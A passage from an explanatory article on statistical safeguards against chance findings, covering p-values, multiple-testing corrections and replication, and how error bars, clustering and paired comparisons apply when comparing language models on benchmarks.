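# Statistical safeguards against chance findings in research on AI models

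## How chance produces findings, and the three safeguards

Statistical safeguards against chance findings are procedures that keep researchers from mistaking random variation for a discovery. Research on AI models has many sources of random variation, including which questions a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) happens to contain, which answer a language model gives on a particular run, and the random numbers used to start a network's training. The main safeguards are significance tests, corrections for the number of tests, and replication. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson laid the foundations of modern significance testing in the 1920s and 1930s. Most of what scientists know about how significance testing fails comes from medicine, psychology and brain imaging.

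### The salmon

The most famous failure was deliberate. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that in 2005 Craig Bennett put a dead salmon in a brain scanner as part of a Dartmouth College project to develop scanning protocols. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. In 2008 Bennett reanalysed the scan for a talk about false positives, and the outcome became a conference poster the following year.

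Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the software tests whether the signal during the photographs differs from the signal during rest. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported that 16 of 8,064 voxels passed this test, several of them in a cluster inside the dead fish's brain cavity. The threshold seemed strict, because a voxel counted only if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand, and only if it had significant neighbours.

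But with 8,064 voxels and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive in each, about eight would pass by chance. Chance could easily produce 16 as well, because neighbouring voxels have similar values, partly due to the smoothing applied in the analysis. False positives therefore tend to occur in clusters, so requiring a cluster gives little protection. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a very lax threshold.

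The salmon study's complaint was that many researchers left out the correction, even though every major software package included it. In the 2010 journal version, which has the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 193 (74%) had used the correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had. People often cite the study as proof that brain scans are worthless. *Go Figure*, a paper about how neuroscientists draw their images, traces this misreading to the study's sole picture, which shows only the result before correction.

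### One test

As a smaller example, a language model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. Guessing would get about 50 right, so the model's score could reflect either ability or luck.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the researcher tries to reject, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model is guessing, so each answer is a coin flip. A hundred coin flips give 60 or more heads 2.8% of the time, so a score of 60 out of 100 has a p-value of 0.028. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at or below a significance threshold, by custom 0.05, so this score is significant.

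The 60 right answers are significant if the researcher asked whether the model does better than guessing. If the researcher had asked whether the model differs from guessing in either direction, 40 or fewer right answers would count as equally extreme, the p-value would double to 0.057, and the same result would miss the threshold. Both questions are legitimate, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, hold that a one-directional question calls for a one-directional test. But the researcher has to choose the question before seeing the model's answers, and a reader usually can't tell whether that happened.

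Calling a result "significant" also doesn't tell readers the size of the effect, which here is 10 percentage points above guessing. Another hundred questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a score of 60 out of 100, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points. Going roughly two standard errors to each side gives a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to about 70%. Intervals computed this way cover the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This interval is wide enough to be consistent with both a model that barely beats guessing and one that answers 70% of questions correctly.

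A test can produce a false positive, in which the researcher accepts that a guessing model has some ability, or a false negative, in which the test misses an ability the model has. The threshold limits the rate of false positives. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists, so raising it makes false negatives less likely. With 100 questions, the model needs 59 right answers for significance. A model with a true accuracy of 60% reaches that score about 62% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 55% only about 24% of the time. Quadrupling the benchmark to 400 questions halves the standard error and raises those figures to 99% and 64%.

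### What a p-value does not mean

A p-value of 0.028 means that a model that was guessing would score at least this well 2.8% of the time. It is not the probability that the model was guessing, because the calculation assumes guessing from the start. If the "model" is a script that flips coins and it gets 60 out of 100 right, the p-value is still 0.028, even though the probability that it was guessing is 100%.

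This mistake is persistent. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. In one survey, 80% of research methods teachers endorsed at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Even *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an American Scientist article by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken about the abuse of p-values, makes the mistake when it introduces the p-value as the probability that a result is "actually the result of random variation".

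A small p-value also doesn't mean that the effect is large. A score of 51% on 10,000 two-option questions gives p ≈ 0.02, but few people would care about a model that beats guessing by one percentage point. And a large p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. A score of 54 out of 100 gives p = 0.24, yet a model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score that low by chance.

### Many tests, and tests that nobody counts

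If the null hypothesis is true, a single test at the 0.05 threshold stays clean 95% of the time. Two independent tests both stay clean 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, and so on. For m independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

which is 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty and 99.4% for a hundred. A lab that tries twenty useless changes to a model and tests each one will, more often than not, have an improvement to announce. The salmon's stricter threshold of 0.001 would not have helped: with 8,064 independent voxels the chance of at least one hit is 99.97%.

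Tests on the same data are seldom independent, and the dependence between them affects the chance of at least one false positive. With m tests, that chance lies between the significance threshold and m times the threshold, according to Cosma Shalizi's online notes, *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024).

All this requires knowing m. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* how easily m can go unreported. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates. When they adjusted for the ages of the participants' fathers, the Beatles listeners came out nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistics legitimate, but the write-up left out the choices that had led to that particular analysis.

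Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by simulating 15,000 experiments per scenario on pure noise, starting with 20 observations in each of two groups. The nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes; report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| If the first test fails, add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
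| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Testing data repeatedly as they accumulate makes false positives more likely, though the practice feels innocent. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested after every additional one and stopped at the first significant result, or at 50, found an effect in pure noise 22% of the time. Because the data overlap heavily, these tests, up to 41 of them, produce a false positive about as often as five independent tests would.

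Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways to analyse the same data. It can produce chance findings even when a researcher runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish tests that researchers specify in advance from tests whose details depend on the data. A p-value depends on what would have happened across many possible data sets. If different data would have led the researcher to exclude different cases or compare different groups, the calculation has to account for those analyses too, even though nobody ran them. Gelman and Loken discuss two papers on the effects of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One team found an effect on women's choice of clothing colour across its whole sample. The other found an effect on voting that ran in opposite directions for single and married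 women. The teams counted different days of the cycle as fertile and excluded different participants, and each found a significant result in the comparison it chose.

In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that this isn't enough, because a researcher who truthfully reports a single analysis might have made any number of different choices had the data been different. Gelman is right about the logic of p-values, but this standard is hard to apply because no reader can check what a researcher would have done with different data. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that every study involves some decisions of this kind and that their own applied work is full of them. They worry most when effects are small and measurements are noisy,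 because these decisions can then produce the entire result.

### How many accepted findings are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. They will accept 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones. Only 80 of the 125 accepted findings, or 64%, are true. More than a third of the significant results are therefore false, even though each test had a false positive rate of only 5%.

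Written out, with s for the share of tested hypotheses that are true:

share of accepted findings that are true = (power × s) / (power × s + threshold × (1 − s))

This is the formula that Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made famous, except that Ioannidis worked with the odds of true to false hypotheses instead of the share. Changing the inputs changes the answer a great deal:

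| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The bottom row resembles a search through many candidates for a few real ones. In Ioannidis's more extreme example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia. About ten are really linked, and the study has 60% power to detect each one. It finds about six real links and about 5,000 false ones, so a variant that just crosses the 0.05 threshold has roughly a 0.1% chance of being real.

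Ioannidis then adds two complications, bias and competition. Bias here means choices in design, analysis or reporting that turn a negative result into a positive one. If that happens to a tenth of the analyses that should have come out negative, the 64% in the example drops to 39%. If ten teams test the same 1,000 hypotheses and a significant result from any team counts as a finding, the 64% drops to 22% even without bias. The 2005 article names artificial intelligence methods as an example of a field where analytical methods are still changing and researchers report only the best results.

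Critics have disputed the title's "most". Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model assumes that no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same title, answered that the equations work with any threshold and that the share of true findings in the worked examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, a later paper on the model, notes that critics also find its assumptions about how many hypotheses are true too pessimistic. These objections leave the arithmetic intact, but nobody knows s for a given field, and without it the formula can't be used to tell whether most of that field's findings are false. The formula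 does show that researchers can reduce the share of false findings by raising power, lowering the threshold, or testing better hypotheses.

### The three safeguards

A significance test limits how often a single comparison shows a difference when none exists. For one planned comparison with enough data, a researcher may need no other safeguard.

A researcher who makes many comparisons needs to correct for the number of tests, which makes each test harder to pass. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings, which allows more discoveries but also a few errors. Corrections reduce power. If the model with 60 right answers were one of twenty under test, the simplest correction would divide the threshold by twenty, to 0.0025.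 A model would then need 65 right answers to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would pass only about 18% of the time, down from 62%. A correction also covers only the tests that researchers count, so the Beatles study would still have passed.

Replication means repeating a study with fresh data, runs or researchers to see whether it produces the same finding. If each of the 1,000 hypotheses must pass two independent tests instead of one, the number of false ones accepted falls from 45 to about 2, and the number of true ones from 80 to 64. The share of accepted findings that are true therefore rises from 64% to 97%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this argument within Ioannidis's framework in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also cite a survey of gene–disease associations in which researchers had studied 166 associations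 three or more times, and only six of those replicated consistently.

Replication helps even when the original researchers never disclosed their choices, provided that the second study follows a fixed plan. Gelman and Loken recount in American Scientist how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists perceive shades of grey as closer to black or white, with a large and significant effect. Before publishing, the psychologists repeated the experiment on a large new sample with a predetermined analysis. Based on the first estimate, the replication had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it produced p = 0.59.

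However, one failed replication does not always show that a finding was due to chance. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power, both will be significant only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, one will be significant and the other will not, which many readers would call a contradiction. Counting the significant results in a set of studies can also understate their combined evidence. Five studies that each give p = 0.10 all miss the 0.05 threshold, but together they give p = 0.01.

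Preregistration, which means fixing and recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results, supports all three safeguards. The p-value then refers to a test that would have been the same whatever the data, the number of tests is on record for the correction, and a replication has a definition of success set in advance. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues asked mainly for disclosure. They wanted researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and show the results with and without exclusions. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn considered preregistration especially important.

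Gelman and Loken are less enthusiastic about preregistration. They say their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. One was a pattern in how rich and poor people vote in rich and poor American states, which they found only after many looks and then confirmed with other elections. They would have missed it if they had been limited to hypotheses formed before they saw the data. They suggest exploring freely and then running a second, preregistered study on new data. Researchers who study a language model can usually run it again, while political scientists can't call another election, so those who study models have less excuse for skipping the second study, though the computing may be expensive.

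### Errors that more data will not fix

Everything so far concerns random error, which differs from sample to sample and shrinks as samples grow. Systematic error pushes every sample in the same direction. Suppose the two-option benchmark lists the correct answer first in 60% of its questions, and the model always picks the first option. The model scores about 60%. On 10,000 questions built the same way, it still scores about 60%, now with a p-value close to zero. The result survives any correction for multiple tests and replicates in every lab that uses the benchmark, whether or not the study was preregistered.

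The test worked correctly here. It rejected the hypothesis that the model was guessing at random, and the model wasn't. The mistake was to conclude that the model therefore knows the subject. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once and cannot show which of them is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies Bennett's lesson to the study of neural networks, likewise separates estimation error, which standard statistics can handle, from failures that it cannot. To catch the benchmark's flaw, a researcher has to suspect it and change the comparison. When the order of the options is shuffled, the score falls to 50%.

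## Comparing two language models on the same benchmark

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes the model's benchmark scores beside those of rivals, with the highest score in bold. Readers want to know whether one model is better than another or merely did better on these particular questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents a method for answering this, assembled from older statistics. Evan Miller works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper started the practice in its current form, and most later work on benchmark statistics extends or criticizes it.

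Miller gives the example of choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, using three real benchmarks: MATH (mathematics problems), HumanEval (Python programming) and MGSM (grade-school maths in several languages).

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 points |
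| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 points |

Dreadnought wins two of the three, and by slightly larger margins than Galleon's on MATH.

### Questions as a sample

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The model's average over that population is its true score, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. With sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average over n questions, the standard error is

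SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n )

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error (SE) is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), which gives about 5 points for 60 right answers out of 100. The 95% confidence interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).

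For the gap between models A and B, the simplest calculation treats their scores as independent:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The statistic z is the gap divided by its standard error. If z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, then p < 0.05. On MGSM, each model's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points. This makes z about 2.1, so Dreadnought's lead looks significant.

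The assumption that benchmark questions are a random sample from a population is open to dispute, because nobody really draws them that way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only error comes from variation in a model's answers, not from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that one model is better at mathematics concerns generalised accuracy,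 so it needs the wider error bars that include error from the choice of questions.

### Questions that come in groups

MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail in Swahili too, so the 2,500 answers carry less information than answers to 2,500 unrelated questions would. If a model always solved a problem in every language or in none, MGSM would effectively have 250 questions, and the true standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 answers as independent.

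Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, use the data to work out where:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel out if answers within a group are unrelated, which leaves the standard error close to its naive value.

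Miller measured the difference with Anthropic models on MGSM and on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each passage. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Worth this many independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
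| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but pins down a model's score less precisely.

The correction uses the benchmark's own groups to estimate how much groups vary, so it works poorly when the benchmark has few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a maths problem from one template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second design, naive 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a computational counterpart of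 the clustered standard error, raised that only to 85%.

Qiu estimates ρ, the correlation between questions in the same group, from earlier results and multiplies the naive standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group. This correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. It also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, even when all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository. Resampling whole repositories does not work in that case because there is only one to resample.

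### Comparing question by question

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 50. If the scores are treated as independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7 points and z is 1.4. But if both models answered the same questions, they can be compared question by question. Say that both got 48 right, A alone got another 12, and B alone got another 2. The models then differ on only 14 questions, so the standard error of the gap falls to 3.6 points and z rises to 2.8. If instead A alone had got 30 right and B alone 20, the totals could be the same but z would stay at 1.4.

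The paired calculation takes the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each question and applies the ordinary formula to those differences:

SE_paired = √( [Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)] / n ) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. Pairing helps whenever r is positive, that is, whenever the two models tend to find the same questions hard. For grouped questions, the clustered formula applies to the differences in the same way. Miller's paired results for the fictional models, with clustering on MGSM, are:

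| Benchmark | Galleon's lead | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

On MGSM, correcting for clustering raises the standard error of the gap from 1.3 to about 2.2 points, and correcting for pairing then lowers it to 1.7. z is then 1.6, so Dreadnought's lead is no longer significant. Galleon's lead on MATH remains clearly significant.

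Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is the better model. This goes a little too far, because the HumanEval and MGSM intervals still include Dreadnought leads of six or seven points. The data show that Galleon is better at questions like those in MATH, but not which model is better at questions like those in HumanEval and MGSM.

A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, which readers of a published table seldom have. Wang offers a rough substitute based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two models' scores is close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n questions. The unpaired calculation gives a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

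### Several answers to each question

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. With K answers to each question, averaged per question, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance of the model's success rate from question to question, and W is the average variance of a single answer around that rate. Averaging more answers per question reduces only W's contribution to the total variance. Miller calculates the effect for a benchmark on which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The answers to each question have to be averaged first, because ten answers to one question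 form a group, just as ten translations of it do.

If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, an evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the right option instead of sampling answers. This eliminates W.

Another shortcut, lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), can increase V. At temperature zero a model gives its likeliest answer every time. On a true/false test, it then always gets right a question it used to get right 51% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 49% of the time. In Miller's example this triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but extra answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the score. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

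Miller recommended resampling but gave no measurements of how much it helps on real benchmarks. Wang supplied them. Once models are compared in pairs, noise from the answers usually exceeds noise from the questions, so averaging and pairing work best together. On HumanEval, with a model at about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these figures for the gap that just reaches p = 0.05:

| Method | Gap needed |
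|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the noise from question difficulty, and averaging removes most of the noise in the answers, so using only one leaves the other source of noise in place. Wang also criticises evaluators who rerun the same questions with different seeds and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

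### How many questions a 3-point gap needs

An evaluator can use the same quantities before running anything, to work out how large a benchmark has to be. For a gap of size δ, the number of independent questions is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

z_α/2 is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared term is 7.85. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success rates.

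Miller's worked example assumes δ = 0.03, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and no noise in the answers. Miller uses ω² = 1/9, calculates that 969 questions are needed, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But under those assumptions ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct number is 727.

The assumption of noiseless answers matters far more than the slip. It holds only if the evaluator can read off probabilities, which doesn't work for models that reason before they answer. With W = 1/6 for each model, the formula gives:

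| How the models answer | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| Probabilities read off directly | 727 |
| Ten answers per question | about 1,020 |
| One answer per question | about 3,630 |

So 1,000 questions are about right for a patient evaluator but far too few for a hasty one. Grouped questions raise all three numbers. Real figures also depend on the models being compared. Two versions of the same model usually agree on more questions than two unrelated models do, so a smaller benchmark can tell them apart.

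### When the benchmark is small

Many newer benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions, because experts have to write them. In "Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred ...", Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that Miller's formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), break down on such small sets. Their examples include a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions and a mathematics exam with 15 problems.

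A 95% interval based on the standard error √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) fails most visibly at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Just below a perfect score, the interval can extend past 100%.

To measure the problem at ordinary scores, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They call the poor calibration "fairly catastrophic", which overstates a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5%, though the intervals do worse on smaller sets. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) independently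 reports coverage below 95% throughout, and lowest for small sets and high accuracies.

For a single model there are two easy replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that the observed score would not lead a test to reject, using the standard error that each candidate accuracy implies. With p for the observed score and z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

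The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, which is how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all accuracies as equally plausible. After S right and F wrong answers, the updated plausibilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the middle 95% of it is the credible interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy lies in that interval with 95% probability. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 83.9% to 99.9%.

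Bayesian methods are more useful in complicated cases. An analyst can draw pairs of accuracies from the distributions for models A and B and count how often A's is higher, which directly estimates the probability that A is better. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage for every number of questions. When two models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method had coverage well below the target on small question sets.

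These simulations favored the Bayesian methods, though, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the methods assume as a prior. A Bayesian interval with the correct prior has the right average coverage by construction. In other simulations, where the prior didn't match the true distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than Miller's and often did better. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks.

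*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It tested many interval methods on fewer than 100 questions. For two models answering the same right-or-wrong questions, a method by Bonett and Price had fewer false positives and better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 questions. The Bonett–Price method is itself a normal approximation, but it adds one imaginary question that only model A gets right and one that only model B gets right. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, because they were almost always too narrow at these sample sizes.

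The choice of method can determine whether a lead counts as significant. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41. In the case most favourable to Astra, it would have solved every problem Fable solved and four more. Miller's paired formula then gives z = 2.1, a significant lead. However, the Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.5 to +20 points, which includes zero, and an exact test on the four problems that separate the models gives p = 0.125, so four problems are too few to establish a difference even if there is one.

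For one or two models on independent questions, Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals address most of the objection without a prior. Grouped questions and partial credit are harder to handle, and researchers have developed Bayesian tools mainly for these cases. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for grouped data, and *Don’t Pass@𝑘* treats partly correct answers, formatting errors and refusals as separate outcomes.

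### What developers and evaluators report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. When evaluators do report standard errors, they are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate them by 40 to 60%.

OpenAI's tables for Astra cover dozens of benchmarks and give no error bars. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Astra scored 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and OpenAI's previous model 94.6%. If each model answered each question once, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb, which is larger than either of Astra's leads. OpenAI also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among settings for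 how hard the model works. Picking the best of several noisy scores biases the reported score upwards. Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the accompanying technical document does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

Anthropic, Miller's employer, follows the advice to some extent. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a small drop in one accuracy score as "within error bars". But it takes most figures for other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards. These overall scores don't allow a paired comparison, which was Miller's easiest way to gain precision. Companies would have to publish their results for each question to make that possible.

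Independent evaluators have gone further. Ehrenberg (2026) announced in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that this programming benchmark would run each model three times to reduce variance. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, compares Wilson intervals with intervals that allow for grouping. The grouped intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide for individual models, and the paper's figures show the wider interval where the two disagree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered formulas from two models to any number.

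Part of the delay may be due to a lack of software. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the statistical methods had long existed without a standard, tested implementation.

### What the error bars leave out

All of these intervals cover only random error. A change in the test conditions can move a score by more than the interval's width.

Two models' scores are harder to compare if the models received different prompts. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI ran Astra with an added message telling it, among other things, to avoid creating excessive test files and to follow the conventions of the existing code. Astra scored 64.5% and its predecessor 60.6%. OpenAI says it did not optimise the prompt for the benchmark, but its footnote describes the message only for Astra, so some of the 3.9-point gap may come from the message.

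Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score on every rerun. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. The drop is far larger than any sampling error, but it can't be attributed to contamination alone because the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST tried to prevent contamination by starting to test models on data that developers cannot see.

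The grading can be biased too. Many evaluators have a language model grade the answers and justify this by its high agreement with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, significance tests on such grades produced the most false positives when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, a level that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader with a slight preference, say for longer answers, adds little noise to hide that preference. Arawjo corrects for the bias by having humans grade a random subset of the answers, estimating the model's bias from it, and adjusting the tests.

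Even a precise score may measure something other than the intended skill. Keller and colleagues estimated how hard each GPQA Diamond question was for 22 language models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Either the labels are unreliable, or the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. In the second case, a high score may not indicate the kind of expertise it would in a person.

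## Retesting claimed gains in reasoning

A researcher who proposes a new training method claims that it would work again, not just that one finished model beats another, so luck during training matters as well as luck during the test. Such claims multiplied after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Research groups soon published many methods for improving small open models at mathematics. Most used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Others used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

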